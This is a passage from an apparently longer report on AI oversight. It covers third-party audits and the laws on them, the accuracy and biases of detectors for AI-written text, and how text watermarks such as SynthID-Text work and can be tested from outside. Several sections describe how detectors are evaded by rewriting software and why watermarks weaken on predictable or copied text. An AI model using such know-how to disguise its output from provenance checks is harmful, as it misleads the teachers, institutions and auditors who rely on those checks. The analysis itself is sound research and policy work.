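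Accreditation addresses competence as well as independence. An accrediting body would check an auditor's qualifications and methods and could withdraw its approval. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while traditional auditors know how to examine controls and evidence, but neither group is automatically qualified to assess a whole AI system. Desai also warns that an expensive process could exclude smaller developers. The process could also exclude smaller auditors, including university researchers, if its requirements suit large accounting firms.

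None of these measures changes who picks and pays the auditor. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal body that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and choose and pay the auditor for each audit. These companies could no longer shop for a lenient auditor, and an auditor would not lose future income by giving one of them a bad report.

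The best evidence that it matters who appoints and pays an auditor comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

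The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. The repeated measurements may have mattered a great deal, and they are harder to copy for AI. Two inspectors should get similar numbers from the same chimney, but auditors could honestly disagree about how well a company manages the risks of its models.

Joining the clearinghouse is optional, so a company that expects a bad report can stay out unless customers or the government insist on an audit. The clearinghouse would also need to be neutral. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more open to partisan influence, and gives this as a reason for using private auditors under federal oversight. But a federal body that accredits and assigns those auditors would be open to the same influence.

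An effective audit system needs sound methods and a scope that matches the harms as much as it needs independent auditors. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. The last danger grows with the auditor's reputation, because a company can use a respected auditor's narrow report to answer criticism on subjects the auditor never examined. The center's companion article, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend.

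### The rules as they stand

Several commitments and laws on AI audits existed by December 2026, and they differ mainly in whether they require an audit or deal with who may carry one out.

| Rule | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what independence means, and when the audit must finish |
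| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers must have an independent audit every year | Whether the audits will reach harms short of a catastrophe |
| California SB 813 | A state agency gathers working groups to set standards for auditors | The standards themselves |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must join a state register | How much registration will reveal about an auditor's quality |
| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission studies how to license auditors | Whether licensing will follow |
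| EU code of practice | Signatories have outside evaluators test their riskiest models | How readily companies will use the exceptions |

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of oversight a company should have under the accord: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

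The accord had no deadlines until December, when Stan reported those the White House had published. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

This order is awkward because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. If the auditor spends that month advising on the standards, it will later judge its own advice, which is the conflict Desai describes. If the auditor stays out of the drafting, the company alone decides what it will be audited against and could set standards it already meets. Desai also notes that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, so two companies could keep the same promise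 with assessments of very different quality.

Illinois has gone furthest in law. SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year and sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. The Transparency Coalition, which commented on the bill's wording, calls the audits the act's foundation. Developers must also publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance. Catastrophic risk is a sensible priority, but an auditor who works from that plan may never look at a chatbot that encourages delusions or gives bad medical advice. The Center for Democracy and Technology's warning about neglected harms applies here.

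California's SB 813 calls for the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for auditing organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. A narrow definition of an audit would let unqualified firms sell the same service under another name, and a broad one could stop academics and journalists from testing a chatbot without registering.

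Virginia's HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend legislation for licensing auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. Of the three states, only Illinois has made audits compulsory, while the other two are working out who should be allowed to do them. Goyal and colleagues mention that some bills in Congress would require audits of frontier companies nationwide.

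The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but companies can sign it to show how they comply with a binding law, the EU's AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to their own tests. They need not do so if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The company appoints the evaluator and is the first to judge whether either exception applies. The second exception will be easy to use while there are few qualified evaluators.

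### What New York City's audit law produced

New York City's audit law for automated hiring tools, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is the best available test of such laws. Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses one of these tools to have an independent auditor examine it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law does not set a minimum ratio.

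The city's rules define independence more precisely than the White House accord does. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. It also must not work for the employer or the tool's vendor during the audit, or have a financial interest in either. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked how well the law was working by having 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the documents an applicant should be able to find. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

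An employer that has published no audit may still be complying with the law. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. The employer may use no such tool, may have concluded that its recruiters have enough say in the decision for the law not to apply, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart.

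Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but the published audits probably over-represent good results, because an employer that expected a bad one could avoid publishing it by dropping the tool or deciding that the law did not apply. The Center for Democracy and Technology concludes that the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

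The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because applicants rarely know that a program has ranked them. When the department reviewed 32 companies, it found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

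Auditing a hiring tool is much simpler than auditing a language model. The audit covers one question about one kind of decision, using a formula set by New York City and data the employer already holds. The duty also falls on the organisation that uses the tool, while the Illinois law applies to the company that develops the model. New York's experience is therefore little guide to auditing a language model. It is more useful as a warning against letting companies decide whether a law applies to them and then waiting for complaints.

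Illinois should find the first problem easier to avoid. Thousands of employers might use a hiring tool, but only a few companies develop frontier models and most of them are well known, so a missing report would be easy to notice. It would be harder to notice that a report left out an important model or product. The state would need staff who can read an audit closely enough to see what it omits.

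## Recognising AI-written text from its wording

A teacher who suspects that ChatGPT wrote a student's essay has only the text to judge from, and an audit of ChatGPT would be little help in finding out where that text came from. A detector is a program that estimates from wording alone whether AI wrote a text. It works without the provider's help, so anyone can use one. The best detectors now make few mistakes on ordinary chatbot prose, but when one flags an essay as AI-written, that can still be poor evidence against the student.

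### How detectors work

Several early detectors relied on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model gives a probability to every word that could come next. To calculate perplexity, the detector takes the probability p that the model gave to each of the n words that actually appear:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity is a sign of AI-written text, but not proof, because people write predictable prose too. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the examples of standard technical wording and of people writing in a second language.

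DetectGPT, a method from 2023, makes many altered versions of a text by replacing some of its words, then calculates whether the model suspected of writing the text is less likely to produce them than the original. A chatbot usually picks words that are among the most likely, so almost any change makes its text less likely, whereas changes to human writing can make it more or less likely.

Perplexity also depends on the subject. A chatbot's recipe for seaweed ice cream contains surprising words because the request was strange. Binoculars, published in 2024, corrects for this with two models. It divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how low a probability one model gives the other's predictions at the same points in the text. A low ratio means the words are no more surprising than the words a model would have produced.

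Most commercial detectors now use a classifier, a neural network trained on many texts labelled as human or AI. The detector company Pangram also searches for human texts that its classifier wrongly flags as AI and retrains the classifier on them.

Detectors often report a percentage, but "98% AI" does not necessarily mean a 98% chance that AI wrote the text. Pangram's program splits a document into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags each window whose estimated probability of containing AI text is above 0.75. The score is the share of windows flagged, and it can depend heavily on window size. When NeurIPS (2026), a leading AI conference, checked about 970 papers, 42.7% of them scored 90% or more with the standard windows, but only 12.7% did with windows of about 100 words.

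### How often current detectors are wrong

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared three commercial detectors and one older free one. They collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, then asked four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, to write a counterpart to each. The free detector, a classifier trained on GPT-2 output, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre, while the commercial ones did far better.

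| Type of passage | Error | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long: novels, résumés | Human text flagged | 0–0.5% | 0.1–0.3% | 0% |
| | AI text missed | 0–3.2% | 0–0.6% | 0% |
| Medium: news, blogs | Human text flagged | 0.5–1.0% | 0–0.3% | 0–0.1% |
| | AI text missed | 0–4.5% | 0–2.1% | 0–1.0% |
| Short: product and restaurant reviews | Human text flagged | 1.0–2.4% | 1.7–2.2% | 0.5–0.8% |
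| | AI text missed | 0.5–7.0% | 0–4.5% | 0–2.0% |
| Any genre, under 50 words | Human text flagged | 0–3.3% | Not tested | 0–2.5% |
| | AI text missed | 0–44% | Not tested | 0–22% |

The ranges cover different genres and models. The worst figures for very short passages come from only about nine news items per model.

These results slightly overstate the accuracy of all the detectors. A detector flags a text when its score passes a threshold, and Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages they tested it on. When they used a threshold of 0.5 for everything, Pangram still flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, so by the rule of three its actual false positive rate on such text is probably below 0.15%. It missed 1% to 3% of the AI text, while Originality.ai missed 3% to 37%, depending on the model.

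The research group Epoch AI repeated the comparison with newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and the detector versions available in June 2026. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each by 99 published authors.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Human fiction flagged | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| AI text missed, simple request | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
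| AI text missed, imitating an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| AI text missed, imitating a scientist | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Ordinary text from newer models was no harder to detect than text from older ones. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the detectors Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts and 200 texts from recent models.

Other products are much worse. *Watching the detectors* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a test of five popular commercial detectors on about 6,000 computer security papers from before ChatGPT and on AI-written versions of them. False positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and the share of AI text missed ranged from 0.3% to 99.6%. Two of the five performed well until the researchers made small changes to the AI text. The researchers concluded that such tools are unsuitable for high-stakes decisions. That conclusion is too broad as a statement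 about accuracy on unaltered text, where the best products are far more accurate than the worst, but a school that buys a detector without seeing independent tests could get either.

Error rates rise sharply when someone tries to avoid detection, though studies disagree about how much. After Jabarian and Imas ran AI passages through software sold for evading detectors, GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the long ones. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), detectors missed more than 96% of AI-rewritten abstracts after similar treatment. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, reports that Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of the publication Indicator, produced 588 AI samples aimed at Pangram's weaknesses, and that Pangram labelled 86% of them human. These are worst-case rates, but people with the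 most to hide are also the most likely to try to evade detection.

### Text that a person wrote and AI edited

All of these tests compare purely human text with purely AI text, but much real writing is a mixture. For Schnell's own paper, for example, GPT-5.6 Pro proposed structures and drafted portions, and Schnell then rewrote most sections. A detector can't determine whether that paper is "AI-written", because the answer depends on whether the rule being applied concerns the ideas, the first draft or the final words.

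Detectors generally flag more passages when AI has edited them more heavily. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested an open classifier from Pangram on human text that AI had polished. The classifier flagged 8% of passages with extremely minor changes, 13% with minor changes and 65% with major changes. Binoculars, another detector, flagged 5%, 6% and 18%, respectively.

Evidence conflicts on whether detectors flag text as AI-written when the writer used AI only to correct the English. NeurIPS had GPT-5.5 proofread or lightly copyedit 100-word extracts from ten papers published in 2022, and Pangram flagged none of them. But in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, AI lightly edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which people had certainly written, and Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%.

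Chance alone doesn't explain the difference. If Pangram flagged 64% of lightly edited texts, the probability of no flags in ten would be about 1 in 27,000. The studies probably meant different things by a light edit. They also used different thresholds, 0.75 at NeurIPS and 0.5 for the abstracts. A writer can't know how a given edit will score, so an institution that permits light editing should not treat a flag as proof that someone broke the rule. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that Pangram itself does not intend version 4.1 to judge AI translations.

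### What a flag is worth

The detector company Turnitin says it tests its product to keep false positives under 1%, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*. Even at that rate, how likely a flagged essay is to be AI-written depends on the base rate, the share of all essays that AI wrote.

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 90% of AI-written essays (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 5% of the essays, the detector flags 450 of the 500 AI-written essays and 95 of the 9,500 human-written ones. If AI wrote 1%, the detector flags 90 of the 100 AI-written essays and 99 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so just over half of the essays it flags were written by students who did nothing wrong.

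| Essays written by AI | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |

In some settings, the share of text written by AI is now high. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) found in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* that 56% of applicants to one American master's programme in 2025 submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified as AI-written with high confidence, although the programme forbade it. A flag on an essay from that pool is probably right, but cheating by other applicants doesn't make an honest one less likely to be flagged. A student who writes 40 essays without AI during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag if the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays and its errors are independent. If the errors depend on a student's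 writing style, some students may get many false flags while others get none.

A second detector can help a lot if it makes different mistakes. If AI wrote 5% of the essays and two independent detectors were as good as the one in the example, both would flag 405 of the AI-written essays but only about one human essay. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested two detectors of different kinds, an open Pangram classifier and Binoculars, on 1.77 million human-written English web pages from before 2022. They both flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Errors may be less independent on essays. In a 2023 test, seven detectors all wrongly flagged the same 18 of 91 human essays, whereas independent errors would have overlapped on about three at most.

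In 2026, NeurIPS used the detector Pangram to help enforce limits on AI use in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The track allowed AI only for copyediting and similar changes. The organisers rejected 178 papers, 77 of them on the Pangram score alone, and normally allowed no appeal. For another 123 papers, they asked for evidence such as a version history. The organisers had also run Pangram on 159 conference papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, and none had scored even 50%. By the rule of three, the false positive rate could still be as high as 1.9%, or about 18 papers in 970. Other audits put Pangram's rate below 0.1%, which would mean about one. Most of the rejections were therefore probably justified under the policy, but honest authors with very high scores needed the chance to submit a version history at least as much as the authors who got it.

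A flag also doesn't establish everything an institution usually wants to know. Schnell distinguishes four claims: that the text resembles AI output, that AI produced it, that this person used AI, and that this person broke a rule. A detector can provide evidence for the first two at most. For more evidence, a teacher can ask for drafts or have the student explain the argument and apply it to a new case, though a nervous student may struggle to explain an essay they wrote themselves.

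Even without detectors, readers may suspect that a text is AI-written and penalise the writer. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied did not use a detector, but its staff gave lower ratings to essays they suspected of being AI-written. Given one essay that GPTZero labelled AI-written and one it labelled human-written, staff would be more suspicious of the first only about 70% of the time. Applicants never learned of these suspicions, so they could not respond to them.

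### Whether detection has a mathematical limit

Sadasivan and colleagues argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that detection must get worse as models write more like people. They proved a limit for any detector that judges from the text:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, the detection score that Goyal and colleagues used for their probes, is here the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so random guessing still gives 0.5. Total variation distance (TV) measures how different the two kinds of writing are. It is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. TV is 0 if AI and people produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

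If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.04/2, or 0.68. The share of AI texts a detector flags can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV, so with TV at 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Averaging this maximum over every possible false positive rate gives the formula for the limit.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a detector may have more than one text to judge. Suppose 60% of AI texts and 40% of human texts contain some feature, and the two kinds don't differ in any other way. TV is then 0.2, and the best guess about a single text is right only 60% of the time. But someone who has 101 independent texts from the same source, and guesses AI when most have the feature, is right about 98% of the time. As the number of texts grows, TV for the whole collection approaches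 1 exponentially fast. A longer text can help in the same way, since it contains more evidence.

Both results are correct, and they don't conflict. Sadasivan and colleagues prove a limit on what a detector can learn from a given amount of text, while Chakraborty and colleagues calculate how much text would be enough if human and AI writing still differ. Their reply is more useful to a platform examining an account with thousands of posts than to a teacher with one essay. It also assumes that both kinds of writing have fixed, known distributions. Schnell points out that no single distribution of human writing exists, since a novelist, a schoolchild and a mathematician write differently. If a student's natural style resembles a chatbot's, checking more of their essays won't clear them.

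The limit does not yet constrain the best detectors. Pangram's AUROC never fell below 0.9979 in the main comparison by Jabarian and Imas, which requires a TV of at least 0.93 for the texts they used. Ordinary chatbot prose is therefore still very different from most human writing, but it may not remain so. The Reuters Institute reports a suggestion that chatbots' habits come from the preferences of the people who rate answers during training, which companies could change. Companies could also make AI text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a deliberate statistical pattern that increases TV.

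### Writers whom detectors wrongly flag

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese forum, written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the essays as AI-written. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. The detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

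The two groups differed in more than their first language, so the comparison alone doesn't explain the errors. The researchers therefore used ChatGPT to change the essays' vocabulary. When it replaced simple words in the TOEFL essays with richer ones, the average false positive rate fell to about 12%, even though AI had now helped to write them. When it simplified the American essays, detectors flagged more of them. This is strong evidence that the detectors were flagging essays for their limited vocabulary, which lowers perplexity.

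Some later detectors don't show the bias against non-native writers. Schnell cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found no such bias. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on applications from 2020 to 2025. It flagged almost none from the three years before ChatGPT, and they found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. GPTZero gave the researchers free access, and applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write more fluent English than most people who take TOEFL. But the study tested the detector directly on thousands of real applications, and a bias as large as the one in 2023 would have been obvious.

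Some detectors still mistake non-native speakers' writing for AI text. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested detectors on academic writing by non-native speakers, all of it dating from 2018 to 2022. False positive rates ranged from under 1% to nearly 100% on the same texts, and the detectors that relied on how predictable each word was did worst.

Writers in less widely used languages face a greater risk of false accusation. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested free detectors that a school in Kazakhstan could download. One flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh and generally gave human text higher AI scores than machine text. Another wrongly flagged a third of student reports and essays. At that rate, the example of 10,000 essays with 5% written by AI would produce more than 3,000 false accusations. Methods that needed no training examples kept their false positive rate near 1%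 once the researchers had set the threshold on human-written Kazakh, but these methods missed much of the AI text.

Even a detector with equal error rates across groups can flag some groups more often, because people who find English difficult have more reason to use AI for editing. In the study by Isley and colleagues, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic applicants in 2025. If those flags are correct, the gap reflects a difference in behaviour rather than a bias in the detector. A university would still have to decide whether to exclude applicants for using help that mostly improved their grammar and style.

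### Estimating how much of a collection AI wrote

A detector that is unsafe for judging one essay can still measure how much AI writing a large collection contains. The share of texts flagged comes from two sources, the AI texts it catches and the human texts it wrongly flags. If the detector's error rates are known, simple algebra gives the share written by AI:

AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

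In the earlier example, where AI wrote 5% of the essays, the detector flagged 545 of 10,000, or 5.45%. The formula gives (0.0545 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.05, or 5%. This estimate is exactly right even though 95 of the 545 flags are wrong, because the calculation requires only the number of wrong flags, not which essays were wrongly flagged.

Researchers can estimate how much of a collection AI wrote without classifying individual texts. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), Liang and colleagues studied peer reviews, which are experts' reports on papers submitted for publication. They estimated which mixture of human and AI writing would best explain the words in the whole collection. For example, if a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 10% of AI sentences and 1.9% of the collection's sentences, AI wrote about a tenth of the collection's sentences. Real estimates combine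 the frequencies of many words.

Liang and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, AI had substantially modified a small but significant fraction of the reviews at several AI conferences. They found no such change in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. A conference could use this result to write a policy or remind reviewers of the rules, but not as grounds for accusing any particular reviewer.

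The error rates are the weak point of these estimates. Visokay and colleagues set their detectors' thresholds to give 1% false positives on standard test texts. On real web pages from before 2022, when almost no AI text was online, the open Pangram classifier flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Anyone who assumed a 1% false positive rate would have wrongly concluded that many of these pages were AI-written.

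The researchers used these old pages to measure the false positive rate separately by language, kind of site and length of text, and then corrected the results for 5.1 million pages. They estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The figure for pages with no English, 17%, is less certain because the classifier caught only 36% of AI text in other languages, and the researchers measured that rate on output from 2023 models in a handful of languages. If people have begun to write more like chatbots since 2022, the false positive rate will also be higher today than it was on the old pages.

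Many published figures are just the share of texts that a detector flagged. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that the American Association for Cancer Research used Pangram to check manuscripts submitted in 2024 and found probable AI text in 23% of abstracts and 5% of peer reviews. Pangram's usual false positive rate could explain very little of that 23%. But if Pangram also flags many abstracts that AI has only lightly edited, the figure may include many scientists who wrote their own abstracts and had a chatbot correct the English.

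The people who publish these figures may also have an interest in them. A University of Maryland study used Pangram to estimate that 9% of American newspaper articles contain AI-generated text, and Requarth notes in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that four of the study's authors worked for Pangram. Mantzarlis considers Pangram "probably a pretty solid tool" at scale but sees a wider problem in how detector companies earn their money. Their main customers are large institutions that pay for detectors to help make important decisions about individual texts, which Mantzarlis regards as the worst use of a detector.

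## Watermarks, signed records and the duty to mark AI content

A provider can mark the text its model writes, either through the choice of words or in a signed note attached to a file. This can leave better evidence of the text's origin than a detector can find. The provider can also keep copies of the model's output and search them later. Since 2 August 2026, European law has required providers to mark AI-generated content, including text.

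### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). It takes advantage of the fact that a model often has several acceptable choices for the next token. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) summarises how it works:

1. Before the model chooses a token, the provider's software combines a secret key with the last few tokens of the text.
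2. The result sets off a random number generator, which splits the model's vocabulary into a favoured "green" list and a "red" list. The split changes as the preceding tokens change.
3. The software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's score for every green token. The model then draws its next token at random, as usual, but green tokens now have a better chance.
4. To test a text later, someone with the key recreates the green list at each position and counts the green tokens.

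A person who writes without the key will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The test measures how far the count is above that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens tested, g is the number that are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. An unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green count in unmarked text, so z is how many standard deviations g is above the count expected by chance.

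If γ is 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. A text of that length with 80 green tokens has a z of 4.9, and about one in 450,000 unmarked texts would have that many or more. A text of 25 tokens with 10 green ones has the same share, 40%, but its z is 1.7, and about 7% of unmarked texts that short would have at least 10 green tokens by chance.

This is much better than a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing. In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, that detector flagged 95 that students had written themselves. A watermark test on 200 tokens of each essay, with a threshold of 4.9, would wrongly flag 0.02 essays on average. The key also splits the vocabulary regardless of style, so simple English does not by itself make a text look watermarked.

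The arithmetic assumes that every token is a separate piece of evidence. If a sentence of 25 tokens contains 10 green ones and a text repeats it eight times, the count is 80 out of 200 and z is again 4.9, but the text provides only one sentence's worth of evidence. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that repetition can make the z-score inaccurate, and builds its green lists to allow an exact test instead. Counting each repeated sequence only once also helps. Eight different posts from one account, each with 10 green tokens out of 25, would be much stronger evidence than one sentence repeated eight times.

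### Why predictable text carries little signal

The watermark can work only where more than one next token is plausible. Adding δ to a token's score multiplies its weight by e^δ, which is 7.4 if δ is 2. Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and" and gives "overcast" and "grey" a 50% chance each. If only "overcast" is green, its probability rises to 88%.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) contrasts that sentence with one about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". If the model gives "Mathematica" a probability of 99.9%, giving all the other words the same boost lowers that probability only to 99.3%. The model will write "Mathematica" whether the word is green or red, so its appearance is no evidence of a watermark.

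A watermark is weak when the model has few free choices of token. Suppose the watermark raises the green share from 25% to 40% where the model has a choice, but the model has no choice for three-quarters of the tokens. The overall green share is then 28.75%, and 200 tokens give a z-score of only 1.2. The text would need 3,200 tokens, 16 times as many, to reach 4.9. Computer code, quotations and lists of facts are therefore hard to mark. When Claude only corrects the grammar of an essay, it may change too few words for a detector to find the watermark.

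A provider can strengthen the mark by increasing δ, but the model will then more often choose a green word that fits less well.

### SynthID-Text and the models that use it

Google DeepMind designed SynthID-Text to avoid this loss of quality. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that changes how a model picks its words but not how it is trained. The model draws several candidates for the next token from its own probabilities, so a likely token may appear more than once. The key and the preceding tokens determine each candidate's score. The candidates then compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the winner becomes the next token. Someone with the key can later check whether the tokens in a text score higher than expected by chance.

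In one mode, the model picks each word about as often, averaged over many contexts, as it would without the watermark. Another mode slightly lowers text quality to make the watermark stronger, according to Nature Asia. Neither mode can mark a word if all the candidates are the same.

Google tried the quality-preserving mode on live conversations with its Gemini chatbot and assessed about 20 million responses. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates did not differ significantly between marked and unmarked answers. People who compared answers side by side did not notice a difference in quality either. The ratings are good evidence that ordinary users would not mind the watermark, but a small loss of accuracy could easily go unnoticed. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes research which found that other watermarks can make models less useful for some tasks and worse at following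 instructions.

Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced the text watermark in May, and Google open-sourced the software later that year. Search Engine Journal reported in August 2026 that Google marks text from the Gemini app and website. At that time, OpenAI's page on the subject listed marks for images and audio but not for text.

Anthropic watermarks its models' text with a version of SynthID-Text. It began with models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 and has since added the watermark to older ones. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models. Six of them may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it cannot yet reliably limit the watermark to one region.

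### Checking for a watermark without the key

An outsider can check whether a provider watermarks its text by looking for the watermark's side effects. With a fixed key, the same preceding tokens always make the same words more likely. The outsider can have a model write a particular number and then choose one of four fruits, and repeat this many times with different numbers and openings. If a number shifts the choice of fruit in the same way regardless of the opening, the model may have a watermark. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) developed tests of this kind and tried them on three deployed models.

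In September 2026 Desyatirikov tested Claude Fable 5.1 for the watermark Anthropic says it has. Ten versions of the test found no watermark. Experiments on an open model showed how a test could miss a working watermark. SynthID-Text does not mark a token if the sequence of tokens just before it has already appeared. If the software also looks for earlier appearances in the user's prompt, asking the model to copy a number turns off the watermark exactly where the test measures it. Claude may or may not work this way.

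A redesigned test, in which the model had to put the number together itself, did find a shift in Fable's choices. Two other Claude models, which Anthropic was not yet marking, showed no shift. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some numbers than for others, which made the result inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked model from another company also produced a shift as large as Fable's. After Anthropic began marking the two comparison models, one of them developed a shift of the same size with no refusals. The watermark is therefore the most likely explanation.

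All this effort went into confirming what the provider had already announced. An auditor with access to Anthropic's detector could have generated text with Claude, submitted it and had an answer the same day.

### Signed metadata and provider logs

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content. A provider can record in it that AI made the file, and then sign the record. The provider's software calculates a hash of the content and encodes it with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the holder of the private key signed the content and nobody has altered it since. The signature does not show that the content is true.

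Claude attaches a signed record to supported image files under an open standard called C2PA. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* that Adobe, the BBC and several camera makers also use the standard. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* offers a free tool that reads the record without the file leaving the user's device.

Signed metadata is of little use for ordinary text. Someone who copies a paragraph from a signed PDF into an email copies the words but not the metadata. Taking a screenshot or converting the file can also remove it. A watermark stays with copied text because it is in the words themselves.

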